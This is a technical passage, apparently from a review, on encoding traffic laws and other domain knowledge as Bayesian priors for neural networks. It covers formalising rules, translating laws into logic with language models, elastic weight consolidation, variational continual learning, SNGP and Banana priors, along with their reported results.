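The labels for the drivable surface come from map annotations. NuScenes and Argoverse 2 both mark the drivable area, so the knowledge dataset needs no new data collection. Maps are also much cheaper to obtain than recorded traffic, which is why Schlauch and colleagues used every training scene for the rule in their 2022 experiments, even when they withheld 90% of the observations.

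Unlike a static map, a simulator can check rules that depend on other vehicles, such as keeping a safe distance, because it has the exact position of every vehicle at every step. BARK, the simulator that Esterle (2021) describes in *Formalizing and Modeling Traffic Rules Within Interactive Behavior Planning*, includes checks for whether a car has collided or left its road corridor. Checks like these could supply labels for situations too dangerous to stage on a real road.

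Experts can also label cases by hand. Jian, Yu and colleagues did this for Chinese traffic law in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026). They split 5,897 traffic scenarios into 104,608 segments wherever features such as road markings changed, then merged segments with the same combination of features. For each of the 896 resulting combinations, they worked out by hand what the law requires and forbids. Merging made the task manageable, but it assumes that the list of features includes everything that matters legally.

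Finally, someone can translate the text of a law into formal logic, which a program can apply to any number of scenes. Patrikar and colleagues use seven ranked rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in the drivable area ranks second. Their program scores each candidate path by how well it meets the ranked rules, instead of marking it 1 or 0. It then converts the scores into imaginary observations of the candidates, giving more to paths that score higher. This puts the prior on the predictions rather than on the network's weights.

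### What gets lost when a law becomes a formula

The German road traffic regulations (StVO) tell drivers to keep as far to the right as possible. Esterle turns such rules into logic by splitting them into a premise and a conclusion and then adding the negation of each exception to the premise. Here the premise begins as "always", and there are three main exceptions:

- On roads with several lanes in one direction, drivers may ignore the rule if the traffic density justifies it.
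- In built-up areas, except on motorways, they may choose freely among several marked lanes.
- Outside built-up areas, on roads with three lanes in one direction, they may stay in the middle lane where there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane, "even if only now and then".

In Esterle's first version, the result is

$$\neg\,\text{dense} \;\wedge\; (\neg\,\text{built-up} \vee \text{motorway}) \;\wedge\; (\text{built-up} \vee \text{lanes} < 3) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{right-most lane}.$$

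To label candidate paths with this formula, a program must determine whether traffic is dense. The law gives no number, and Esterle found no established threshold that an autonomous vehicle could use. He labels traffic as dense based on the number of vehicles within a certain radius, so the programmer has to choose both the number and the radius, adding something to the law that its drafters left out. On a two-lane motorway with 12 vehicles per kilometre of lane, a threshold of 10 would make the left-lane candidates permissible, while a threshold of 15 would forbid them.

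The formula also drops part of the third exception. The law lets drivers stay in the middle lane only where there is at least occasional traffic to their right, but the formula checks only the number of lanes. On an empty three-lane motorway, the law requires a driver in the middle lane to move over, but the formula does not.

Other exceptions are not on any list. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, encode parts of the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates into Prolog, a programming language. They mention drivers who mount the pavement or pass a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle, so even the drivable-surface rule has justified exceptions. They consider an exhaustive list impossible and add a general condition for abnormal situations, which a vehicle can invoke by giving its reasons.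 This may work for judging a violation afterwards, but a labelling program would still have to recognise an abnormal situation. The Highway Code also mixes legal duties with advice, usually worded as "should", and a label of 1 or 0 does not distinguish between them.

Leaving out some of a rule's exceptions does less harm in a soft prior than in a hard constraint, because the model can still learn the exceptions from observations. But it can learn only those that appear often enough in the data, and few recorded scenes will include an ambulance squeezing past.

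### Language models as translators

Translating laws by hand is slow, so several groups use language models instead. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic, which can express time limits.

To avoid relying on human help, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to write Prolog code for twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. Their four-stage prompt has the model identify who may or may not do what, describe the scene in words, map it to logical terms and then write the code. By their manual assessment, 15 of the 20 translations were correct. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples produced 12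 correct translations, and the same simpler prompt produced 11 when the rules were reworded in a form of Logical English. The four-stage prompt corrected four of the simpler prompt's errors and introduced one, which is too small a difference to establish that it is better.

All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. The generated code captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently establish which rule takes precedence when two conflict. It also tended to turn a rule such as "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, because basic Prolog has no built-in way to represent time.

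When the law used a vague term, the model often wrote a condition such as "safe distance" without defining it. Zin and colleagues could count such a translation as faithful to the law, but a program cannot use it to label paths until someone supplies a distance. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may well make fewer logical errors, but they could not get the distance from the law, because the law does not specify one.

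Jian and colleagues tested an earlier step, deciding which situations a law applies to. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to match each to a list of 227 scenario features. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For example, it often matched a provision to intersections or pedestrian crossings just because the provision mentioned traffic lights. After Jian and colleagues trained a short set of additional inputs for each feature, 76% of the proposed matches were correct, and the model still found 95% of the correct ones. In a knowledge dataset, the remaining false matches would apply provisions to scenes where they do not hold, causing systematic label errors that would not average out with more data.

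### Three conditions, and how each can fail

The three conditions in Schlauch and colleagues' 2024 paper help to decide whether a rule is worth this effort. One is that the knowledge must be closely related to the task. The drivable-surface rule fails this condition if the task is to predict pedestrians' paths. A program could label candidate paths for a pedestrian as easily as for a car, but pedestrians spend most of their time on the pavement, so the prior would push the predictions in the wrong direction. Schlauch and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists out of their Argoverse 2 experiments.

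The knowledge must also map to what the model predicts. A ban on using a hand-held phone while driving does not meet this requirement. Phone use affects how people drive, so the ban is relevant, but none of the 415 candidate paths complies with it or violates it, because a driver could follow any of them with or without a phone in her hand.

The last condition is that someone can estimate the posterior over the model's parameters after the knowledge task. Customers can't do this if a company offers a prediction model only as an online service, because they see its predictions but not its weights. Even with full access, it can be difficult. Schlauch and colleagues (2022) say their method suits a wide range of models, but they exclude recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, because the necessary approximation is typically more involved for these networks.

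## Learning a prior over network weights from the labelled rule

Training a network on the rule's labels gives a single value for each weight. A prior must also specify how tightly the labels constrain each weight, because that determines how much the observations can change it later. Methods differ in how they estimate this, how much detail they keep and how much computation they need.

### From one posterior to the next prior

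The two-stage procedure extends to any number of rules. Let D₁, …, D_{M−1} be knowledge datasets, one for each rule, and let D_M be the observational dataset. Starting from the uninformative prior π₀(θ), the posterior after dataset i is

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_i) \;\propto\; p(D_i \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

The second factor, the posterior from the previous stage, serves as the prior. If the recursion could be computed exactly, the order of the datasets would not matter, and the result would match training on all of them at once. Separate stages are useful because each needs only its own data. A team can therefore reuse the prior learned from a rule, or add a stage when new data arrive, as Schlauch and colleagues noted in 2022.

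Nobody can compute the posterior over a neural network's weights exactly. It has no closed formula, and its normalising constant is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Even a Gaussian approximation is too big to store in full. ResNet-50, the image network inside the 2024 driving model, has more than 20 million weights, so a table of the covariance between each pair would need over 200 trillion entries. Practical methods use a Gaussian centred on the weights learned from the knowledge task, with a simplified covariance.

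### Why ordinary training can lose the rule

The simplest way to use the knowledge task is to train a network on the rule, then continue training it on observations. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses the ability to do an earlier task because training on a new one changes weights that the earlier task depended on.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained one network on several versions of the same recognition task in turn. Each version shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so all were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first version fell quickly once the network started on the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more accuracy on the first version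 but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When the penalty was larger for weights that mattered more to the first version, the network learned both. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that such a penalty greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns the new task slightly less well.

Other continual learning methods address forgetting by storing and replaying old examples, or by adding new parts to the network for each task. Schlauch and colleagues chose penalty-based methods because they need neither and because the penalty has the form of a prior. Training on both sets of labels at once would also prevent forgetting, but they point out that it requires a dataset in which every scene has both labels.

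A continual learner, though, should still perform well on the first task after training on later ones, while a traffic predictor only has to predict traffic. If drivers on some road regularly cut a corner, the predictor should lose that part of the rule. A penalty that is ideal for preventing forgetting may therefore be too strong for a soft constraint.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues named their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It rests on the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian fitted at its peak. Let θ\* be the weights at the end of the knowledge task. The negative log posterior has a minimum there, so its slope is zero and the first term that matters in its Taylor expansion is quadratic:

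$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_K) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. If the curvature along some weight is high, a small change in that weight makes the rule's labels much less probable. EWC keeps only the diagonal of H, one number per weight, and estimates it from the Fisher information Fᵢ. This needs only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. In the second stage the network minimises

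$$L(\theta) = L_O(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where L_O is the loss on the observations. This is the Gaussian penalty with mean θᵢ\* and variance 1/(λFᵢ). Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare it to a set of springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered most.

The derivation also determines what λ, the strength of the prior, should be. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that with two tasks, EWC is a diagonal Laplace approximation in which λ takes the place of the number of independent examples in the first task. If λ were set to that number, labelling ten times as many scenes would make the penalty for changing each weight ten times larger, so it is useful that EWC lets the user set λ separately.

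When the network learns the rule very well, a common shortcut for calculating Fisher information can make the penalty too weak. The shortcut, called the empirical Fisher, uses the squared gradient of the loss on the labels in the dataset. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that examples the network fits well then contribute almost nothing to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget them. Suppose the network gives a path a 99% chance of staying on the road, and the label agrees. The squared gradient with respect to the path's score is 0.01², or 0.0001. Averaging instead over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, as the definition of Fisher information requires, gives 0.0099, which is 99 times as large.

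For the drivable-surface rule, the shortcut therefore protects borderline paths but gives little protection to obvious ones, such as a path through a building. Wiest removes the dependence on gradient size and reports a gain over EWC of 2.00 percentage points (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07) on ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark. The experiments cover several kinds of model but not priors built from rules.

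With more than one rule, the first can also be counted twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár points out that the weights after the second task already reflect the penalty from the first, so two penalties double-count the first task's data. The correct recursion has a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the curvatures added up. *Progress & Compress* (2018) uses a very similar version to Huszár's, called online EWC, and adds gradual forgetting of old tasks.

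### The arithmetic for one weight

Suppose the network has a single weight. The knowledge task puts it at 2.0 with a precision of 100. Precision is one over the variance, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. The observations alone would put it at 1.0 with a precision of 25. Up to a constant, the loss in the second stage is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{25}{2}(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{100}{2}(\theta-2)^2.$$

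Setting the derivative to zero gives 25(θ − 1) + 100(θ − 2) = 0, so θ = 225/125 = 1.8. The result is the average of the two values, weighted by their precisions.

| Prior precision | Precision of the observations | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.2 |
| 10 (prior scaled by 0.1) | 25 | 1.29 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 25 | 1.0 |

The second row has sixteen times as many observations of the same quality, and they outweigh the rule with no change in settings. The third row has as few observations as the first, but a tenth of the prior strength.

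A real network has millions of such weights, and the rule constrains some more than others. If a weight hardly affects how well the network fits the rule's labels, its prior precision is close to zero and the observations can move it to any value. The method therefore differs from simply keeping every weight near its starting value.

### A mean and a standard deviation for every weight

In their 2022 experiments, Schlauch and colleagues used a variational method, which learns the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each weight instead of a single value. This doubles the number of parameters. At every training step, the computer draws a random value for each weight from its Gaussian, measures the loss, and adjusts the means and standard deviations. If the predictions are sensitive to a weight, noise in it increases the loss, so training shrinks its standard deviation. The standard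 deviations at the end of the knowledge task therefore show how tightly the rule constrains each weight.

The specific method comes from Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (GVCL). At stage t it looks for the Gaussian q_t that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big).$$

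The first term is the average log-likelihood of the data over weights drawn from q_t. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q_t has moved from the previous stage's Gaussian, multiplied by a factor β between 0 and 1. For a single weight with prior mean m and standard deviation s, and new mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2} - \log\frac{\sigma}{s}.$$

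The first part is the same squared penalty as before, with the learned 1/s² as the precision. The rest penalises a change in the standard deviation and is zero when σ equals s.

With β = 1 this is ordinary variational inference. Smaller values often give better predictions. Loo and colleagues use 0.05 to 0.2, and Schlauch and colleagues set β to one over the batch size, or about 0.08. A small β has little effect on the rule's pull on the means, provided both stages use the same β, because it makes the Gaussian from the first stage narrower, and the higher precision cancels the smaller factor in the second stage. Loo and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, the method becomes online EWC. To make the rule count for more or less, they use a second factor, λ, which scales the precision that comes from earlier data.

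Training a variational network can also switch off units that later tasks might need. If a unit contributes little to the first task, the KL term returns its incoming weights to their wide prior, which makes them noisy. Training then gives the unit a strongly negative bias, so that it always outputs zero and the noise doesn't affect the predictions. The bias has a small standard deviation, so the unit usually stays off in later tasks. A network that needs few units for the drivable-surface rule could therefore start training on the observations with less capacity than its size suggests. Loo and colleagues counter this by adding a few scaling and shifting parameters for each task. Schlauch and colleagues kept CoverNet's architecture, which has no such parameters.

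### Treating only the last layer in full

The variational network was slow. In 2022 it trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the ordinary networks, and each of its predictions averaged seven random draws of the weights. Schlauch and colleagues therefore turned in 2024 to the spectral normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which estimates uncertainty only in the last layer of a network.

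The layers below it form a feature extractor, which turns the picture of the scene into a list of numbers. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps stop the extractor from mapping very different scenes to nearly the same numbers. The last layer is a Gaussian process, approximated by 1,024 fixed random functions of those numbers. Each candidate path's score is a weighted sum of the 1,024 values, and only the sum's weights need training in this layer. Their covariance matrix has about a million entries, which is easy to store, so the last layer can have a Laplace approximation with a full covariance, including the dependencies between weights that EWC drops.

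The two parts of the network have different penalties. Write θ_L for the last layer's weights and θ_E for the extractor's, with asterisks for their values after the knowledge task, and let P be the precision matrix of the last layer. The loss for the observations is then

$$L_O(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_L}{2}(\theta_L-\theta_L^*)^\top P\,(\theta_L-\theta_L^*) + \frac{\lambda_E}{2}\,\lVert\theta_E-\theta_E^*\rVert^2.$$

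The preprint puts a minus sign in front of both penalties, although it minimises the loss. This must be a misprint, because in the one-weight example a minus sign would let the loss fall without limit as the weight moved away from 2.0. Kirkpatrick et al. and Huszár both use a plus sign.

The weak point of this design is the extractor's penalty, which is equal on every weight. The same kind of penalty kept Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network from learning its second task, and here it covers most of the network. The last layer has about 425,000 weights (1,024 for each of 415 candidates), compared with more than 20 million in ResNet-50. Schlauch and colleagues argue that the simple penalty should suffice because the two tasks are so closely related that features for one should suit the other. This is plausible, because the network sees the same kind of picture in both tasks, whereas Kirkpatrick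 and colleagues' shuffled-digit tasks had completely different inputs.

The SNGP trains much faster than the variational network. On one Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics card, with 10% of the NuScenes observations, the variational network took around 120 hours to converge, the SNGP with the rule as its prior took 8, and the unmodified CoverNet took 6. The SNGP also needs only one pass through the network for each prediction.

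### Pre-training keeps the starting point and drops the penalty

Most engineers would use a simpler method. They would train on the rule, then start from the resulting weights and train on the observations with no penalty. Boulton and colleagues did this for the drivable-surface rule before anyone turned that rule into a prior. In the one-weight example, the weight starts at 2.0 and ends at 1.0 if training runs long enough, however firmly the rule had fixed it.

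If training stops early, the weight ends somewhere in between. With a step size of 0.01, for example, each step of gradient descent closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The weight is at 1.75 after one step, close to the Bayesian answer of 1.8, and at 1.06 after ten. Pre-training can thus imitate a prior, but how strongly it does so depends on how long training runs, not on the evidence. A weight that has no effect on the observation loss keeps its pre-trained value of 2.0, with or without a penalty.

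A pre-trained network can therefore retain too much of the rule as well as too little. With few observations, the predictions of Schlauch and colleagues' pre-trained network stayed on the road more than any other network's, but they could be worse than those of a network never trained on the rule. Schlauch and colleagues attribute this to a starting point that was too biased towards drivability. Short training may have contributed, at least in the 2022 experiments, where the ordinary networks made 20 passes through the data whatever its size, so with a tenth of the observations they took a tenth as many steps away from the starting point.

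The clearest measurement of what the penalty adds comes from image recognition. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They recorded its weights as they trained it a little further, then used the average of those weights as the mean of a Gaussian prior and their spread to estimate its covariance. Part of the covariance was diagonal, and part described a few directions in which many weights vary together. They widened the Gaussian by a factor chosen on held-out data and used it as the prior for new tasks.

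One of these tasks was classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared three ways of using the same pre-trained network. The first used it only as a starting point, the second added the penalty, and the third averaged the predictions of ten networks drawn from the posterior. The table shows the percentage of test images each method misclassified, averaged over five runs.

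| Labelled images | Starting point only | With the penalty | With the penalty, averaging ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 50,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

With 100 labelled images, the penalty alone reduced the error by almost 12 percentage points, and averaging reduced it by another 6. With 50,000 images, the differences nearly disappeared, as expected when the data outweigh the prior. The gain was also smaller with ten images than with a hundred, perhaps because ten labels provide too little information about the classes for any prior on the features to compensate. The prior increased the error in one case, where the pre-training had used labels and the new task was to tell pet breeds apart from only five images. The error was 98.2% with the prior and averaging, and 94.5% with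 the starting point alone.

Making the prior takes about as much computation as 30 passes of pre-training, but it only has to be done once. Training a single network with the penalty then takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging takes about five times as much computation for training and ten times as much for each prediction. These results are good evidence that a distribution over weights carries more knowledge from one task to the next than a starting point does, though that knowledge came from over a million real photographs rather than from a rule.

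The robotics system in *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a knowledge dataset. It was designed to recognise household objects from brief human demonstrations and to ask for help when unsure. The designers produced synthetic images of each object they knew about, using either rendering software or an image generator with prompts such as "A jersey on a table". They trained a small network for each object on these images, on top of a fixed vision model. A Laplace approximation then turned the trained weights into a prior for learning from real images, and the posterior from each demonstration became the prior for the next.

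Lee and colleagues compared the full prior with one that kept only its mean, which amounts to pre-training, and with no prior. Over nine demonstrations of increasing difficulty, the robot needed an average of 1.5 requests for help to reach 85% precision with the full prior, 2.4 with the mean alone and 4.3 with no prior. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.060, 0.092 and 0.177 respectively. The full prior did best and no prior did worst on all four of their measures, but the test covered only ten objects and five runs, and results varied enough between runs that neighbouring versions overlapped on some measures.

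### Where the Bayesian reading is loose

Schlauch and colleagues' two stages use different likelihoods, one for the 415 separate verdicts on a scene and one for the driver's single choice. Bayes' rule allows this if the same parameters govern both kinds of data. That condition fails here, because no real process generates both a map-checking program's verdicts and drivers' decisions from one set of network weights. The resulting prior is better understood as a useful bias towards compliant paths than as anyone's belief about the weights.

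Adding 5 to all 415 scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it flips many of the network's verdicts in the knowledge task from off the road to on it. The knowledge task therefore fixes the overall level of the scores, and the penalty resists changes to that level even though the level doesn't affect the predicted path. This can do harm because the weights that control the level in a neural network usually affect other things too.

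The rule's likelihood also overstates how firmly the rule fixes the weights, because it counts the 415 overlapping labels of a scene as independent. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out that more data from the first task always narrows its posterior, even though being certain about the best weights for one task does not justify being certain about the best weights for another. They therefore widen the prior before using it.

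A Gaussian fitted at one peak also describes the posterior only near that peak. Reordering the units of a layer produces an equally good network with very different weights, but the prior gives that network a very low probability. This matters little if the second stage starts from θ\* and a good solution lies nearby. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think there usually is one nearby, because large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well.

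The diagonal covariance in EWC and GVCL is a more serious simplification. Suppose the rule fixes only the sum of two weights, at 4, with a precision of 100, and the knowledge task happens to end with both at 2. If the observations favour 1 and 3, the sum is still 4, so the exact penalty for moving there is zero. A diagonal approximation penalises the change in each weight separately, for a total of 100. If the observations favour 1 and 1, which breaks the rule, the exact penalty is 200, but the diagonal one is still 100, the same as for the harmless change.

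Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that such dependencies matter. Accuracy on new tasks rose sharply when they added a few shared directions to a diagonal covariance, then levelled off as they added more. A full covariance also did better than penalising every weight equally around the same mean. That second result counts against the SNGP's treatment of its feature extractor, although the tasks in that study were less closely related than the two driving tasks. Lee and colleagues use Kronecker factorisation, a compromise that approximates the dependencies within each layer and drops those between layers.

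## Priors built from penalty functions and simulated tasks

The drivable-surface rule could become labels because the network chooses among fixed paths, and a program can check each one. Some knowledge can't be expressed this way. Wanting an image classifier to ignore the background, for example, doesn't determine the correct label for any one image, but we can measure how strongly a network's prediction depends on the background pixels. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee et al., 2024) turns such measurements into a prior over the network's weights.

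### Scoring how badly a network breaks a rule

The Banana method starts with a function φ(h, x) that is zero if the network h satisfies the rule at input x and grows with the severity of the violation. For the image classifier, φ is the squared length of the gradient of the prediction with respect to the background pixels. For a double pendulum with friction, which can only lose energy, φ is the amount by which the predicted next state's energy exceeds the current state's. Both functions can be computed without labelled data.

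A third score encodes a clinical rule about intensive-care patients. The network predicts whether a patient needs treatment for low blood pressure in a given hour, and the rule says yes in two situations:

- The patient has high lactate and low bicarbonate.
- The patient has high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output.

If X_c is the set of inputs that meet either condition, the score is

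$$\phi_{\text{clinical}}(h,x) = \mathbf{1}[x\in X_c]\cdot\max(0,\,1-h(x)).$$

Lactate counts as high above 2.2 mmol/L and bicarbonate as low below 22. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a bicarbonate of 18 meets the first condition, so a network that outputs 0.3 for her receives a penalty of 0.7. This rule could also be written as a knowledge dataset, since it amounts to labelling every input in X_c with a 1.

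The group-fairness score could not. It compares how often the network makes a positive prediction for two groups, a and b:

$$\phi_{\text{fair}}(h,x) = \big(p(h(x)\mid A=a)-p(h(x)\mid A=b)\big)^2.$$

If a network predicts that 50% of one group and 40% of the other have jobs, the score is 0.01. The rule can't be applied to a single person's prediction, so a program has to compute the score over a batch of people. A network that gives everyone the same prediction gets zero, the best possible score, so the score can only supplement real labels.

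To get from scores to a prior, Sam and colleagues treat the rule as if someone had measured φ at each of k unlabelled inputs and found zero every time, with Gaussian measurement error of standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\theta\mid X',\phi)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{\phi(h_\theta,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where X′ is the set of unlabelled inputs and p(θ) is the usual Gaussian centred on zero. The imaginary measurements are pseudo-observations, and τ is the tolerance. With τ = 1, a score of 0.7 at one input makes a network 22% less probable. With τ = 0.1, it makes the network about 40 billion times less probable. As τ grows without limit, the knowledge disappears and the usual Gaussian returns.

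As with a knowledge dataset, the number of inputs also matters, and doubling it has roughly the same effect as halving τ². The fairness score is already a square, and the Gaussian squares it again, so doubling the gap between the groups multiplies the penalty by 16, while small gaps receive almost no penalty.

This distribution is intractable, so Banana approximates it with a Gaussian q whose covariance has low rank:

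$$\Sigma = \sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j v_j^\top + \sigma^2 I.$$

Each v_j is a direction in which many weights vary together. Sam and colleagues use between 10 and 30 of these and keep σ small and fixed. Training adjusts the mean and the directions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\phi(h_\theta,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p\big).$$

This objective has the same two parts as Loo and colleagues' objective. The distribution q then serves as the prior for the labelled data. Sam and colleagues use gradient descent with added noise to draw several networks from the resulting posterior, and they average the networks' predictions.

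### What the Banana prior changed

Sam and colleagues compared Banana with a standard zero-mean Gaussian prior on three tasks, averaging results over five runs. The first uses DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a background patch that correlates with the digit differently in training and testing. The second uses MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and is measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the third, the network predicts a pendulum's next state.

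| Task and measure | Standard prior | Banana |
|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST, accuracy | 76.41% | 78.21% |
| DecoyMNIST, violation score | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| MIMIC-IV, AUROC | 0.6981 | 0.6983 |
| MIMIC-IV, violation score | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum, prediction error | 0.0036 | 0.0041 |
| Pendulum, violation score | 0.0319 | 0.0025 |

The prior helped most on DecoyMNIST, where the training labels encourage the mistake that the rule forbids. Even there, the gain of 1.8 percentage points is only about twice its standard error. On the pendulum, energy violations fell by 92%, but the predictions got slightly worse. That difference may be due to chance, since Banana's error has a standard error of 0.0007. With 18,000 labelled examples, the network could predict well without the rule.

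The gain on MIMIC-IV is negligible. The prior encoded the clinical rule almost perfectly. Before training, networks drawn from it had a violation score of 0.0006, compared with 0.2867 under the standard prior. But after training on 2,000 labelled hours, their score rose to 0.16, practically the same as under the standard prior. Sam and colleagues explain that the rule overlaps with what the networks already learn from the labels. The rise suggests that the labels also contradict the rule. The labels record only whether a patient received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and doctors may often have withheld these, or given fluids instead, when the rule called for treatment. In that case, the soft constraint worked as intended by letting the evidence override it.

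For the fairness score, Sam and colleagues predicted employment in Alabama from 2018 survey data, with Black and White people as the two groups. Networks from Banana had smaller gaps between the groups than networks from the standard prior and were just as accurate.

The shared directions in the covariance were important. When Sam and colleagues used a diagonal Gaussian instead, accuracy on DecoyMNIST dropped to 76.52%, barely better than with the standard prior, and the pendulum's violation score rose to 0.0170. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found the same for priors from photographs. But the networks Sam and colleagues tested were all tiny, with a single hidden layer of 8 units for the digits and the pendulum, so the results don't show that the method works for a network the size of ResNet-50.

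### Moving the prior to another network

A prior over weights fits only one architecture, because the weights of a wider network don't correspond to those of a narrower one. To transfer the prior, Sam and colleagues compare the functions that the networks compute. They draw networks from the finished prior and from a candidate prior for the new architecture, run both groups on the same unlabelled inputs, and adjust the candidate until the two sets of outputs match. This doesn't require the penalty function φ, so a hospital could share a prior learned from clinical rules derived from patient data, even if privacy law prevented it from sharing the rules.

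The result depends heavily on how the outputs are matched. Sam and colleagues moved each prior to a network with a wider hidden layer and measured the violation scores of networks drawn from it. On the pendulum, the wider network's standard prior, which encodes no knowledge, scored 180. Matching only the average output gave 970, probably because nothing constrained the spread of the networks, so individual ones were wildly wrong while their average was about right. Two other techniques worked. Matching the whole distribution of outputs, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, brought the score down to 0.0035. Training a new network to match the average output, then fitting a Gaussian to the weights it passed through during training, gave 0.0.

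### Rules about outputs

Yang, Lorch and colleagues built priors from a narrower kind of rule four years before Banana, in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). An output constraint specifies which outputs are allowed or forbidden in a region of inputs. A network satisfies it to within ε if, at every input in the region, it gives the allowed outputs a total probability of at least 1 − ε, so the constraint is hard only if ε is zero.

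Yang and colleagues offer two versions. The conditional version writes the rule directly into the prior:

$$p_C(\theta) = p(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_g\big(h_\theta(x_t)\mid x_t\big).$$

The inputs x_t are a sample from the region, and p_g is high for allowed outputs and low for others. Training on the real data requires evaluating this product at every step. The amortised version, like Banana, first learns a Gaussian over weights that satisfies the constraint and then reuses it for any number of datasets.

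Yang and colleagues used the conditional version to test the same two clinical conditions on MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the hospital database. The share of sampled inputs where the network broke the rule fell from 78.3% to 13.6%. Test accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 70.6%, but the F₁ score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.222 to 0.290. Violations fell much further than in Banana's test because Yang and colleagues measured them in a region they had chosen outside the training data. That region had no labels to override the rule or to show whether following it was correct.

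Yang and colleagues applied the amortised version to a case where the data and the constraint disagree. COMPAS is a commercial system that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. A network trained to imitate its decisions rated 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of others as high-risk. When they added the constraint that predicted risk must match whether the defendant reoffended within two years, the shares became 33.5% and 30.6%. Agreement with COMPAS fell from 83.7% to 70.8%, because satisfying the constraint means departing from COMPAS's decisions.

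A soft prior can also make a hard constraint practical to enforce. One way to enforce one is to sample networks from the posterior and discard any that violate the constraint. In a small one-dimensional example, this method discarded all 100 networks from an ordinary posterior but only 4% of those from a posterior whose prior included the constraint.

### Penalties applied in every run

The simplest alternative to these priors is to add the violation score to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Sam and colleagues tried this with the same scores, and on DecoyMNIST it did at least as well as their own method, Banana. A single penalised network reached 78.98% accuracy with a violation score of 0.13, and an ensemble of such networks reached 81.80% with 0.14, compared with 78.21% and 0.44 for Banana. This is probably because the penalty applies the rule itself throughout training,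 whereas Banana replaces the rule with a Gaussian, which becomes less accurate as training on the labels moves the weights away from its centre. On MIMIC-IV the methods were indistinguishable. The pendulum results are hard to interpret because the reported error is 0.186 for single penalised networks and 0.00032 for ensembles. Averaging a few networks can't normally reduce an error almost 600-fold, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

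Posterior regularisation applies the penalty in a Bayesian setting by penalising violations in the networks sampled from the posterior, without changing the prior. Sam and colleagues did not run it, but they expect it to perform about as well as the ensemble of penalised networks.

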